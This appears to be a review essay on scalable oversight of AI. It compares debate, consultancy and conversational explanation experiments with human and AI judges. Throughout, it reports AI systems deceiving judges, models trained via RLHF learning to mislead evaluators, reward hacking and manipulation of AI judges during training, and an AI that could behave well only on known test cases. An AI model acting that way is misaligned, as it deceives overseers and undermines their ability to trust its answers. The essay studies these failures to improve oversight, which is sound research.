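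The content of the questions made little difference either:

- Players who accused an agent directly were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who never did.
- Players who asked about specific facts of the case, such as times or access logs, were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the rest.
- Most players put much the same questions to both agents, but this was not clearly linked to success.

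The first two differences could be due to chance. Still, it makes sense that asking about the facts didn't help, because both agents had the same case file as the player, so the players had no evidence to withhold, unlike Hartwig's police trainees.

The agents' style was a better clue to which one was lying than their claims were. The deceptive agent answered with a question three times as often as the truthful one. It hedged, with words such as "perhaps" or "probably", in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the truthful agent. A simple statistical model that used these signs, along with the length of the answers and the number of ellipses, identified the liar in 75.6% of games. Simply choosing the agent that wrote fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time.

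The comparison is unfair to the players, because the statistical model learned from other games in which the liar's identity was known, while most players were probably seeing the game for the first time. The signs may also be peculiar to GPT-4.1 and its instructions, and a developer who knew about them could train them away. Still, they show that the players' questions drew out useful evidence that the players failed to use. Someone who read the transcripts afterwards, knowing what to look for, might have done better than the person who asked the questions.

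### Chatting about an AI system's advice

Designers of decision tools have reason to care whether conversation helps. At a bank or hospital, an AI system may give a recommendation with an explanation, and the person in charge has to decide whether to follow it. Researchers call people's reliance on such a system appropriate when they follow its good advice and reject its bad advice.

Written explanations often help only when the AI's advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points overall, but they made no detectable difference to how often people overruled wrong advice (37.7% with an explanation, 40.0% without).

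*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people make better decisions when they can ask questions about an AI system's explanation ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). The 306 participants decided whether each of ten applicants deserved a loan, then saw the recommendation of an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and decided again. Some saw only the recommendation. Others could also explore the reasons for it on a dashboard, in a scripted chat where they picked questions from a menu, or in a free conversation with an assistant based on GPT-4. The dashboard and both chats used the same five explanation methods, so their content was fairly similar.

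| | Recommendation only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Free chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Agreed with the AI system | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Gave up a wrong answer when the AI system was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average time spent | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 52 minutes | 62 minutes |

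All three kinds of explanation made people agree with the AI system more often, but none clearly made them more accurate. This is because, when people first disagreed with the AI system, explanations tended to make them accept its corrections but also made them abandon right answers. The free chat made people abandon right answers most often, and clearly more often than the dashboard did. As with GPT-3.5, people would have scored higher, at 70%, by always following the advice.

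Each person saw only about three wrong recommendations, so the figures for how often people kept a right answer are rough. The dashboard was also interactive, because people chose which explanations to look at. The comparison therefore shows the effect of adding conversation to an interactive display, which may differ from the effect of adding it to a plain written explanation.

He and colleagues say that conversation improved people's understanding of the AI system, but they found no reliable improvement over the dashboard in their tests. People who used the free chat did worse on the one objective measure. When they listed the three facts about an applicant that mattered most, their lists matched the AI system's ranking less closely than the lists of people who used the other tools. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning that people think they understand how something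 works better than they do. Getting a fluent answer to their own question could easily strengthen that illusion.

He and colleagues also tried a scripted chat that asked people to compare their own reasons with the AI system's. It did no better than the ordinary scripted chat. When people who used it had the right answer and the AI system gave wrong advice, they kept their answer 26% of the time.

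A newer experiment by Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, compared conversation with a fixed text. The researchers asked 42 people to predict how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour, with help from a statistical model. They had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made odd mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Everyone could see charts of how the model used each fact. During practice, half could also ask an AI assistant about the charts, while the others had a written list of questions and answers on the same topics. Everyone then made new predictions without this help.

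| | AI assistant | Written questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% correct | 47% correct |
| Questions about where the model goes wrong | 34% correct | 31% correct |

Both groups had a lower average error than the model's 120.6, with no clear difference between the two groups. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed any difference that wasn't large. Participants also made little use of the available help, and feedback after each practice prediction may have taught them most of what they needed. The result agrees with the better-matched experiments on tutoring and persuasion, where a text that anticipated people's questions did about as well as a conversation.

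*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarises more encouraging earlier research, in which conversation led to more appropriate reliance than static explanations did, alongside studies in which it made people rely too much on wrong answers. The results may differ partly because of what people do with their doubts. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues planted plausible errors in GPT-4's replies and recorded 77 people as they used it to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip.

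Some of the people who accepted the most errors had hesitated over a reply and asked follow-up questions, but still adopted the false information. People who accepted few errors tended to read the task carefully before starting and to work more independently after checking a reply. These are only correlations, and careful people may avoid mistakes for other reasons.

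## Human judges who hear two opposing AI systems

A person questioning one AI system has to guess what it is leaving out. In a debate, a second AI system with the same information has a reason to point out those omissions. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether debate makes human judges more accurate. One experiment also compared judges who joined in with judges who only read the debate, an unusually direct test of live exchange.

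### From written arguments to live debate

Parrish and colleagues ran two experiments in 2022 using hard questions about long texts. People who knew a text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and judges who hadn't read the whole text tried to pick the right answer. Reading the arguments didn't make judges more accurate, and adding a round of counter-arguments in the second experiment didn't help either. In the first experiment, however, judges were more accurate when they saw passages that people had selected from the text.

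Those judges only read, but Michael and colleagues let judges take part in debates and consultancies about science-fiction stories, including the one about Pashkov. The judge could question the experts after every round and chose when to stop. The experts could quote short passages, which the software highlighted to show the judge that they were word for word. Most of the 19 people who argued and judged were student debaters. GPT-4 replaced the human experts in some sessions.

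| | Sessions | Average rounds | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 2.7 | 84% |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 4.0 | 74% |
| Debate between AI systems | 87 | 3.8 | 78% |
| Consultancy with an AI system | 76 | 4.2 | 80% |

When the debaters and consultants were human experts, judges did better in debates than in consultancies, though the difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Consultants assigned a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, even though the judge could keep asking questions for a small penalty. If half of the consultants defended right answers, judges must have accepted about 88% of those, which gives a truth advantage of about 48 points.

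Judges more easily caught GPT-4 when it was wrong. They were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it defended a right one, which gives a truth advantage of 61 points. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can spot a consultant who lies clumsily but always have some doubt about an honest one. GPT-4 also wasted much of its space in debates, where 35% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations.

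Human consultancies left judges overconfident. On the logarithmic scoring rule, judges averaged −1.24 after a human consultancy and −0.89 after a human debate. A judge who answered 50–50 at the start and asked nothing would have scored −1. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of why the consultancy average fell below that.

The researchers did not assign sessions to the four conditions at random. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but only developed the consultancies in June, and the participants changed in between. Since judges could ask questions in every condition, the experiment also can't separate the benefit of an opponent from the benefit of the judge's own questions.

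### Joining in or only reading

Khan and colleagues separated the two by running both debate and consultancy in a static and an interactive version.

| Protocol | AI experts | Who questions them | Who gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static consultancy | One | GPT-4-Turbo | A person who reads the transcript |
| Interactive consultancy | One | The human judge | The same person |
| Static debate | Two | Nobody | A person who reads the transcript |
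| Interactive debate | Two | The human judge | The same person |

The experts were GPT-4-Turbo models. For each turn, the researchers generated 16 arguments and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Every exchange had three rounds, so a judge who took part could step in twice. Consultants could write twice as much per turn as each debater, so consultations and debates had the same total length. As in the earlier experiment, software checked every quotation against the story.

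The 21 judges were paid workers who had spent a week in training and another in a trial phase. They gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions without learning whether they were right. They were correct about 88% of the time after debates and 78% of the time after consultancies. In a separate test, people who saw only a question and its two possible answers were right 60% of the time.

Judges who took part in a debate were exactly as accurate as judges who only read one. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because a judge who takes part can steer the debaters towards points that are still unclear.

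The researchers divided the verdicts roughly equally, with about 238 per protocol. At accuracy near 88%, the difference between two protocols has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of about eight points. Joining in therefore probably didn't help a great deal, but it could have helped or harmed by three or four points without being detected. These figures slightly overstate the experiment's precision because they treat the verdicts as independent, although the same judges and questions recur.

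The researchers also report no significant difference between the two kinds of consultancy. However, debate's lead over consultancy was clearer in the static versions (*p* = 0.001) than in the interactive ones (*p* = 0.048). Since the two debate groups did equally well, this suggests that judges in consultancy did slightly better when they asked their own questions. I estimate from the *p*-values that the difference was roughly five points, which could still be due to chance.

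If that gap is real, a judge's questions help more when no opponent is there to ask them. Tests with AI judges on a larger set of 400 questions also suggest this. Judges in consultancy became more accurate with extra rounds of questions, as they grew less willing to believe the consultants. Extra rounds did not improve accuracy in debate, and AI judges who took part in the debates did worse than those who only read them.

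AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate. The debaters write their opening arguments without seeing each other's, so a one-round debate is two independent arguments. For these judges, hearing both sides seems to have mattered more than the replies.

### What judges failed to find out

One of the static debates shows how an opponent can help a judge who asks no questions. The question was about Teena, a girl who goes on a hike with her friend Eddie. The right answer was that they look for uranium, find none and have lunch, and the wrong one was that Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

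The debater defending the wrong answer produced verified quotations in which Eddie explains isotopes and chain reactions. The opponent pointed out that they came from the wrong scene, since Eddie gives this explanation later, over dinner, after Teena's mother asks what a radioisotope is. A judge with only the first debater would have had to think to ask where in the story each quotation came from, and then trust the answer.

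Both research teams read through the sessions that ended in wrong verdicts and recorded the causes. A single mistake could have several.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Michael: consultancy | Michael: debate | Khan: consultancy | Khan: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| Honest expert used the evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
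| Judge overlooked or misread something | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent properly | – | 21% | – | 26% |

The percentages from Michael and colleagues are based on only about 25 wrong verdicts in debate and about 25 in consultancy. Khan and colleagues recorded 161 wrong verdicts in total. Their judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates.

In consultancies, judges usually went wrong because they never saw some of the evidence, though they often asked for it. When a consultant offers no evidence against its own answer, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In the Khan experiment, only 14% of consultancy errors came from judges who went along with a consultant despite having no plausible evidence. Most of the deceived judges had seen real quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer.

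Silence is more informative in debates because an opponent who has read the story will probably challenge a false claim, so an unchallenged claim becomes more believable. This depends on the opponent being competent. The most common cause of error in debates was an honest debater who overlooked a decisive passage or repeated an old quotation instead of finding a new one. Judges also stopped too soon. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could reply.

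These causes suggest that debate should improve as the experts become more skilled, while consultancy should get worse. Khan and colleagues found that when they made the experts more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Human judges were also less accurate when they read debates between weaker models.

The pattern may not last, because dishonest debaters will improve too. Michael and colleagues point out that their debaters may have missed a winning strategy for the dishonest side. Training had also made GPT-4-Turbo less likely to lie, and the researchers had to adjust its instructions to stop it from conceding when it was arguing for the wrong answer, so an AI system that lies more readily could do better.

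### When judges already have a view

In 2025, Rahman and colleagues tested debate on a subject people have strong opinions about, factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The judges held either mainstream or sceptical views. They interacted with the AI systems in both debate and consultancy, and were up to about ten percentage points more accurate after debates. Judges with mainstream views gained the most, but sceptics also moved towards the right answers.

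Carro and colleagues chose scientific subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and quantum computers. They collected 507 judgments from people who each took part in only one session. Each person chose between two statements, then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy in a live chat, and then chose again.

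In one debate, the correct statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the wrong one was that it funded research and then concluded such flights were not viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other debater, writing at the same time, argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A quick search would have settled the question, but the participants had agreed not to look anything up, and the debaters had no source text to quote.

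| | Read a debate (92 people) | Questioned one AI system (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before | 58% | 57% |
| Average confidence after | 68% | 73% |

Reading a debate improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount (*p* = 0.028), but questioning one AI system (consultancy) did not improve it at all. In the consultancy group, 41 people started with the right answer and 39 with the wrong one. Of the 34 who changed their answers, about 17 moved in each direction, almost exactly as expected if they had changed at random. In the debate group, 23 people changed their answers, 19 to the right answer and four to the wrong one. Random changes would have moved about 14 to the right answer and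 nine to the wrong one.

The live conversations therefore persuaded people without making them more accurate, and increased their confidence more than the debates did. But the live conversations had one expert and the static debates had two, so the presence of an opponent, rather than the format, could explain the whole difference.

The debate group's improvement also looks less impressive because the group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve. A group of this size could have reached its final accuracy of 57.6% by guessing. The nine-point gap between the two groups at the end could also be due to chance.

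A third group of 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a related subject. After the debate about supersonic flights, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a passenger service or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, about the same as people who answered the question the debaters had discussed, but again not clearly better than guessing.

### Panels of human judges

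After reading the debate, some participants in the study by Carro and colleagues discussed it for three to ten minutes in online groups of two to four, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Reading the debate had raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%. After the discussion, their accuracy was 62.2%, but their average confidence had risen from 66% to 71%.

Other judges heard two AI systems argue opposite sides, then discussed the debate. Their accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion, but both increases could be due to chance. In the puzzles that Trouche and colleagues used, one person who understood the answer could prove it to the rest. The debate judges had only the debaters' word for most of the facts, so they had little evidence to prove an answer.

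Accuracy was highest when the researchers combined people's answers by vote. They sorted 216 people who had read debates into 72 groups of three, using each person's answer from after reading but before any discussion. A simple majority vote was right 62.5% of the time and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3%, up from 43.1% and 45.8% before the debates. Most of that gain came from the debates, since individuals in the reading and discussion groups were already right about 61% of the time after reading.

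Voting is more useful when the individual judges are better. The majority of three independent judges will be right about 66% of the time if each judge is right 61% of the time, and about 96% of the time if each is right 88% of the time. Khan and colleagues saw a similar improvement after debates, where combining up to six verdicts on the same question raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had seen a separately generated debate, so the vote could correct for an honest debater's poor choice of quotations as well as a judge's mistake.

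In both experiments, judges were right more often when they were more confident. In the static debates that Khan and colleagues ran, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. In the study by Carro and colleagues, counting only verdicts with at least 75% confidence raised accuracy from 61% to 74%.

### AI systems as judges

Most tests of debate now use AI judges, which are cheaper than human judges and can read thousands of transcripts. The results depend heavily on whether the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped weaker AI judges when only the debaters could read the source text. When everyone had the same information, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also finds a benefit only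 when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This may explain why AI judges benefited less than people did from the debates about scientific subjects. Carro and colleagues found that several of the AI judges already knew most of the answers. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The small models also tended to favour whichever argument came first, which a debater could exploit without saying anything false.

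Researchers have also begun to train debaters using an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Carro and colleagues describe two such experiments from 2026. In one, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In the other experiment, accuracy on math problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

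### How much the quotations explain

Verified quotations help judges. When Khan and colleagues removed them in a test with AI judges, accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy because the dishonest side could make up its own version of the story. Judges were more accurate when the experts could give only quotations than when they could also give arguments. The arguments apparently helped the dishonest side present real passages misleadingly. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

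Consultants could also use quotations. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed an average of 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% in human debates, yet judges were less accurate in consultancies. Quotations help explain why judges did much better than guessing in both formats, but the amount of quoted text can't explain why they did better in debates. That difference depended on which passages the judge saw and whether somebody pointed out what was wrong with them.

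The second expert made a difference mainly when the first was wrong. With a truthful human consultant, judges reached the right answer about 88% of the time, slightly more often than in debates (84%). With a dishonest one, they reached it only 60% of the time. Judges can't know in advance whether a consultant is truthful, so a second expert protects them from a dishonest one while only slightly reducing their accuracy when the consultant is truthful.

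How much this protection is worth depends on how often a single expert would be right. If *p* is again that share and the judges' behaviour stays the same, consultancy has an accuracy of

0.88*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*)

This reaches debate's 84% when *p* is about 0.86. A judge could then do equally well by believing everything the expert said, without asking any questions. The opponent improves accuracy when *p* is lower, but when *p* is higher, the opponent is useful mainly for detecting an expert who has become less reliable than the judge thinks.

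It is unclear whether human judges need the two experts to reply to each other or just need to hear both. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from one or two rounds, while AI judges in the Khan experiment did best after one or two. None of the later experiments with human judges compared a full debate with two independently written arguments, the control used in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. The Teena debate suggests that replies can matter, since the judge learned that the isotope quotations came from the wrong scene only because the opponent had read them and answered.

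## Designing and testing interactive oversight

Anyone who sets up a review of an AI system's answers has to decide who asks the questions, what the system sees and when the review ends. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Designers therefore have to rely on experiments, which cover some of these choices much better than others.

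| Design choice | Evidence from people judging AI systems |
|---|---|
| The judge asks questions or only reads | One direct comparison, no clear difference |
| The expert sees the judge's leaning or doesn't | None |
| Free questions or checks fixed in advance | None for fixed checks, only theory |
| Answers with or without checkable evidence | Direct comparison with AI judges only |
| One expert or two | Several comparisons, mostly favouring two |
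| Feedback from known cases or none | Comparisons of constant feedback with none |
| Stopping at will or at a preset threshold | None |

### Who asks and who decides

Judges who ask their own questions can clear up whatever confuses them, but the benefit has been hard to detect. Khan and colleagues compared judges who could ask questions with judges who could not, and found no difference in debates and perhaps a small one with a single expert. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* mentions preliminary runs in which letting an AI judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy.

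Questioning is a skill, which is a reason to separate the questioner from the judge. Experienced police officers did no better when they chose the questions than when they watched a colleague do the questioning, yet students who only watched interviews by a few exceptional interrogators were right more than 90% of the time. An organisation might therefore do better with a few good questioners and many judges. This may not carry over to AI oversight, because confessions made judging the interrogations much easier and an AI system may not confess.

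One person can question the expert while another, who only reads the transcript, gives the verdict. Readers build no rapport with the expert, and several can vote on the same exchange. But they cannot ask about a point they have misunderstood, and they may still trust an expert more just because someone questioned it. Letting the reader send back one question might keep most of both advantages, but this is untested.

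### What the expert can see

Knowing which way the judge is leaning can help both honest and dishonest experts. Michael and colleagues let debaters see the judge's probabilities, while Carro and colleagues hid judges' starting beliefs from debaters. Neither team compared showing this information with hiding it, so any recommendation about which to do is an inference.

Hiding the judge's leaning from the expert seems safer when the expert might be dishonest. An honest expert loses little, because a judge with a doubt can ask about it. But the expert can still tell from the questions what worries the judge. In the protocol Zhang and colleagues propose, the judge privately records which checks they have drawn and how much evidence has built up, and the expert sees only the questions.

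### Free questions, fixed checks and evidence

Free questions let a judge pursue something odd that nobody anticipated, but the expert's replies can then steer the conversation. A list of checks written beforehand prevents this but misses whatever its author didn't think of. Mixing free questions with randomly chosen checks is a reasonable compromise, though it has a drawback.

A judge who makes no mistakes must run the random test for matrix products five times to bring the risk of accepting a wrong product below 5%. If the judge tosses a coin each round to decide between the test and a free question, each round has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a wrong product, and the judge needs 11 rounds. This calculation ignores any errors that free questions catch, so the real risk may be lower.

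Demanding checkable evidence gives the judge more to rely on than the expert's word, and it allows a long review to be split into several small ones. Zhang and colleagues compare a person who checks a matrix product by multiplying the two matrices in full with one who spends the same effort on five random tests. Under their assumptions about human error, the person multiplying in full could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, and the person using the tests up to 3.3%. The person using the tests would accept a correct product at least 91% of the time, compared with 94% for full multiplication. If full multiplication were only half as demanding as they assume, it would do about as well as the tests on wrong products and better on correct ones, so the advantage of small checks depends heavily on how hard each task is for a person.

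Evidence from real reviewers is less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. They also cite a 2024 study by Si and others, in which a language model's explanations made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

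True evidence can still give an unfair picture. Holland and colleagues point out that its framing can affect how people interpret it. Requiring verified quotations stops an expert from inventing a passage, but the judge still has to ask what came before and after each quotation.

### A second expert

A second expert can point out what the first one has left out, but it costs more and in some cases adds nothing.

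*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of AI systems on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and the weaker one judged it. The stronger model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer. For three pairs, adding the critic made the judge accept wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without making it reject many more right ones. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit.

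In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges in those pairs checked the answers far less often when a critic was present, and took its disagreement as evidence without verifying it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, who ran these tests, give a different condition in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. They find that the judge must be above a certain level of ability for a critic to help. Five pairs are too few to establish either condition. But if judges do need a minimum level of ability, people who oversee very capable systems could fall below it on some tasks, and a better critic would not be enough.

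In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), some debates included a debater whose arguments contained a cognitive bias. Judges rarely mentioned the bias when they explained their verdicts. Those who decided mainly by looking for inconsistencies sided with the biased debater in two of eight cases, compared with 119 of 188 (63%) for other judges. Eight verdicts are weak evidence, and people who look for inconsistencies may be more careful in other ways. But it would be easy to train half of a group of judges to look for inconsistencies and see whether they do better than the rest.

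### Feedback and stopping

Judges can learn how far to trust an expert if some cases have known answers and the judges find out afterwards whether they were right. Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted to an unreliable AI adviser only when they got this feedback, but also that a good record made the adviser's next error more persuasive.

Experiments have compared feedback after every case with no feedback, so they offer little guidance on how often to give it. An expert that is wrong one time in ten will get four cases with known answers right in a row 66% of the time, so a short perfect record is weak evidence of reliability. It takes 29 such cases to bring the chance of a perfect record below 5%. The known cases also have to resemble the real ones. If they are easier, judges will learn to trust the expert too much, and an AI system that can tell them from real cases could behave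 well only on them.

Zhang and colleagues propose a stopping rule that the judge fixes before the review begins. Each passed check multiplies a running score, by more if false claims rarely pass that check. Passing a check that false claims pass half the time doubles the score. The judge accepts the claim when the score reaches a preset level, which is 20 for a 5% risk, and rejects it after one failed check or when the rounds run out. The risk of accepting a false claim stays below the target however the expert adapts. If judges instead stop when they feel convinced, the expert's persuasiveness determines when the review ends.

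A preset rule can also show when a review is too long. In one of their examples, each check passes a false claim at most one time in five, and the reviewer makes a mistake in 1.5% of checks at first and slightly more often as they tire. The targets are to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. Any fixed length from two to 11 checks meets both targets, but a twelfth check would raise the chance of rejecting a true claim above 20%.

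Many important questions have no check with a known failure rate, so the guarantee wouldn't apply to them. A judge could still write down beforehand what would settle the question. This seems sensible because many wrong verdicts in the human debates came from judges who stopped after one round, but no experiment has tested it.

### When verdicts become a training reward

These choices matter more if the developer uses the verdicts to train the expert, because training strengthens whatever behavior won the judges' approval. Average accuracy is then a poor measure of safety. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer.

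Suppose judges accept 85% of right answers and 40% of ordinary wrong ones, but accept one unusual kind of wrong answer 95% of the time. A test on ordinary wrong answers would show a truth advantage of 45 points. But a system in training tries many kinds of answer, and the reward would favour the kind that judges accept 95% of the time, even if the system has no intention to deceive.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed something like this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained small language models to answer questions about stories and to write programs, using rewards designed to imitate human approval. For one set of story questions, the reward came from a model trained on people's verdicts on the same kind of task, and for another, from a model trained on users' general preferences between chatbots.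 Programs earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests, because people checking code tend to write simple tests.

People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each story question, with the text in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

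| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so they were not getting lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

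The evaluators had little time and could not question the models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a live exchange would have protected them. It might have at first, but if developers trained a system on verdicts from live conversations, they would also be selecting for whatever persuades people in conversation. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a related failure without human judges, in which language models trained on their own verdicts became more persuasive but no more accurate.

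### Training with an opponent

Debate might prevent this, because an opponent that is also in training can be rewarded for exposing what the judge misses in the first system's answers. An early study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), reports that judges became more accurate when models had trained to win debates, though the researchers assigned the debaters their sides instead of letting them propose answers.

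Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested training on open-ended answers in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Flash Lite, judged the solutions and did not change during training. In the ordinary setup, the solver earned a reward whenever the judge approved. In the debate setup, the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. In both setups, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, not for training.

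Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy first rose and then fell. One form of manipulation aimed at the judge appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete and in almost all by 60%. With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy held up.

The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the solver trained on the correct answers. Stable accuracy after the peak matters more than this modest gain, because a developer who has no correct answers can't see when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

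The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with no limit on critique length, it soon won almost every exchange. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced, but they also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training teaches players to exploit the judge by default, unless designers restrict them.

Other results from the same experiments bear on the design choices:

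- When the researchers made the judge weaker, letting the solver reply to the critic helped. With the ordinary judge, early runs found no benefit.
- When they told the solver to give wrong answers, training overcame the instruction, with or without a critic. They call this a mild test, since they did not try a model that had learned to mislead during earlier training.
- When they rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, although it could learn to recognise right and wrong solutions itself. The judge may have been too stubborn or too inconsistent to learn from.

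Wells and colleagues, working at the same time with a similar design, found that solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with unfounded criticisms. Kenton and colleagues say that work stressed that reward hacking got worse, whereas they found that it decreased. They also note that the model Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of its problems, which were easier, and they think this is why its reasoning had to be limited. Both results could hold, because a solver can improve even while the judge's verdicts get worse. Anyone planning to use the verdicts, and not just the trained solver, would have more reason to worry.

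In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training with less compute by generating many answers to each question and picking those that an AI judge rated highest. On hard programming problems, stricter selection raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed that effect. On visual puzzles, however, selecting for approval raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, so relying on a weak judge isn't always harmful. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no detectable difference, but the main experiments used only 28 questions and could have missed a small effect.

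### Systematic errors and safety cases

Voudouris and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Carro and colleagues, argue that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. For example, if a judge always falls for the same statistical fallacy, the debater only has to steer the argument towards a point where that fallacy applies. Trials with randomly chosen claims would underestimate this danger, because a trained debater would look for the judge's weak points.

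Voudouris and colleagues suggest that juries with varied members might help. Carro and colleagues tested this with AI judges given either true or false starting beliefs. In panels of seven different judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy changed little, from 51% to 48%, and requiring panels of three copies to agree reduced it from 49% to 44%. Judges in the varied panels differed in both model and assigned personality, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Human juries would need members whose mistakes differ, and recruiting more people with the same training may not provide that.

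These problems matter for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case in which training by debate makes an AI system honest. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains, their case depends on debate supplying a trustworthy reward. It also depends on assumptions about whether training settles on the intended behaviour, whether the system tries enough alternatives during training, and whether obfuscated arguments could still win.

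The mathematics experiments support the first requirement, but only for an AI judge and questions whose answers researchers can check. Kenton and colleagues call moving to questions whose answers can't be checked the most critical open problem. A safety case would also need evidence about deliberate attempts to fool the judge, since one reliable way of winning could go unnoticed in an average over ordinary debates.

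### The missing experiment

No published trial with human judges has varied both the live exchange and the number of experts while keeping the content the same and using enough people to detect a modest effect. Four groups would be enough:

| | One expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Live | The judge questions the expert | The judge questions both experts, who also answer each other |
| Static | Another judge reads the transcript | Another judge reads the transcript |

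Each live session would supply the transcript for one reader, so the live judge and the reader would see exactly the same words. Readers finish sooner than live judges, so the software could show them each message at its original pace. Sessions with one expert and with two should have the same total word limit.

For each session, a coin toss would decide whether the first expert defends a true or a false claim. The second expert, if there is one, would argue against it. Researchers could then report, for each of the four groups, how often judges accepted the first expert's claim when it was true and how often when it was false, which an ordinary debate between two answers doesn't allow. Judges would give a verdict and a confidence rating before and after the exchange, and would not learn the right answers until the end.

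This design isolates the effect of taking part. It can't show whether a judge's questions draw out better information, because the readers get that information too. To test that, two more groups could read documents of the same length that the experts write without hearing any questions.

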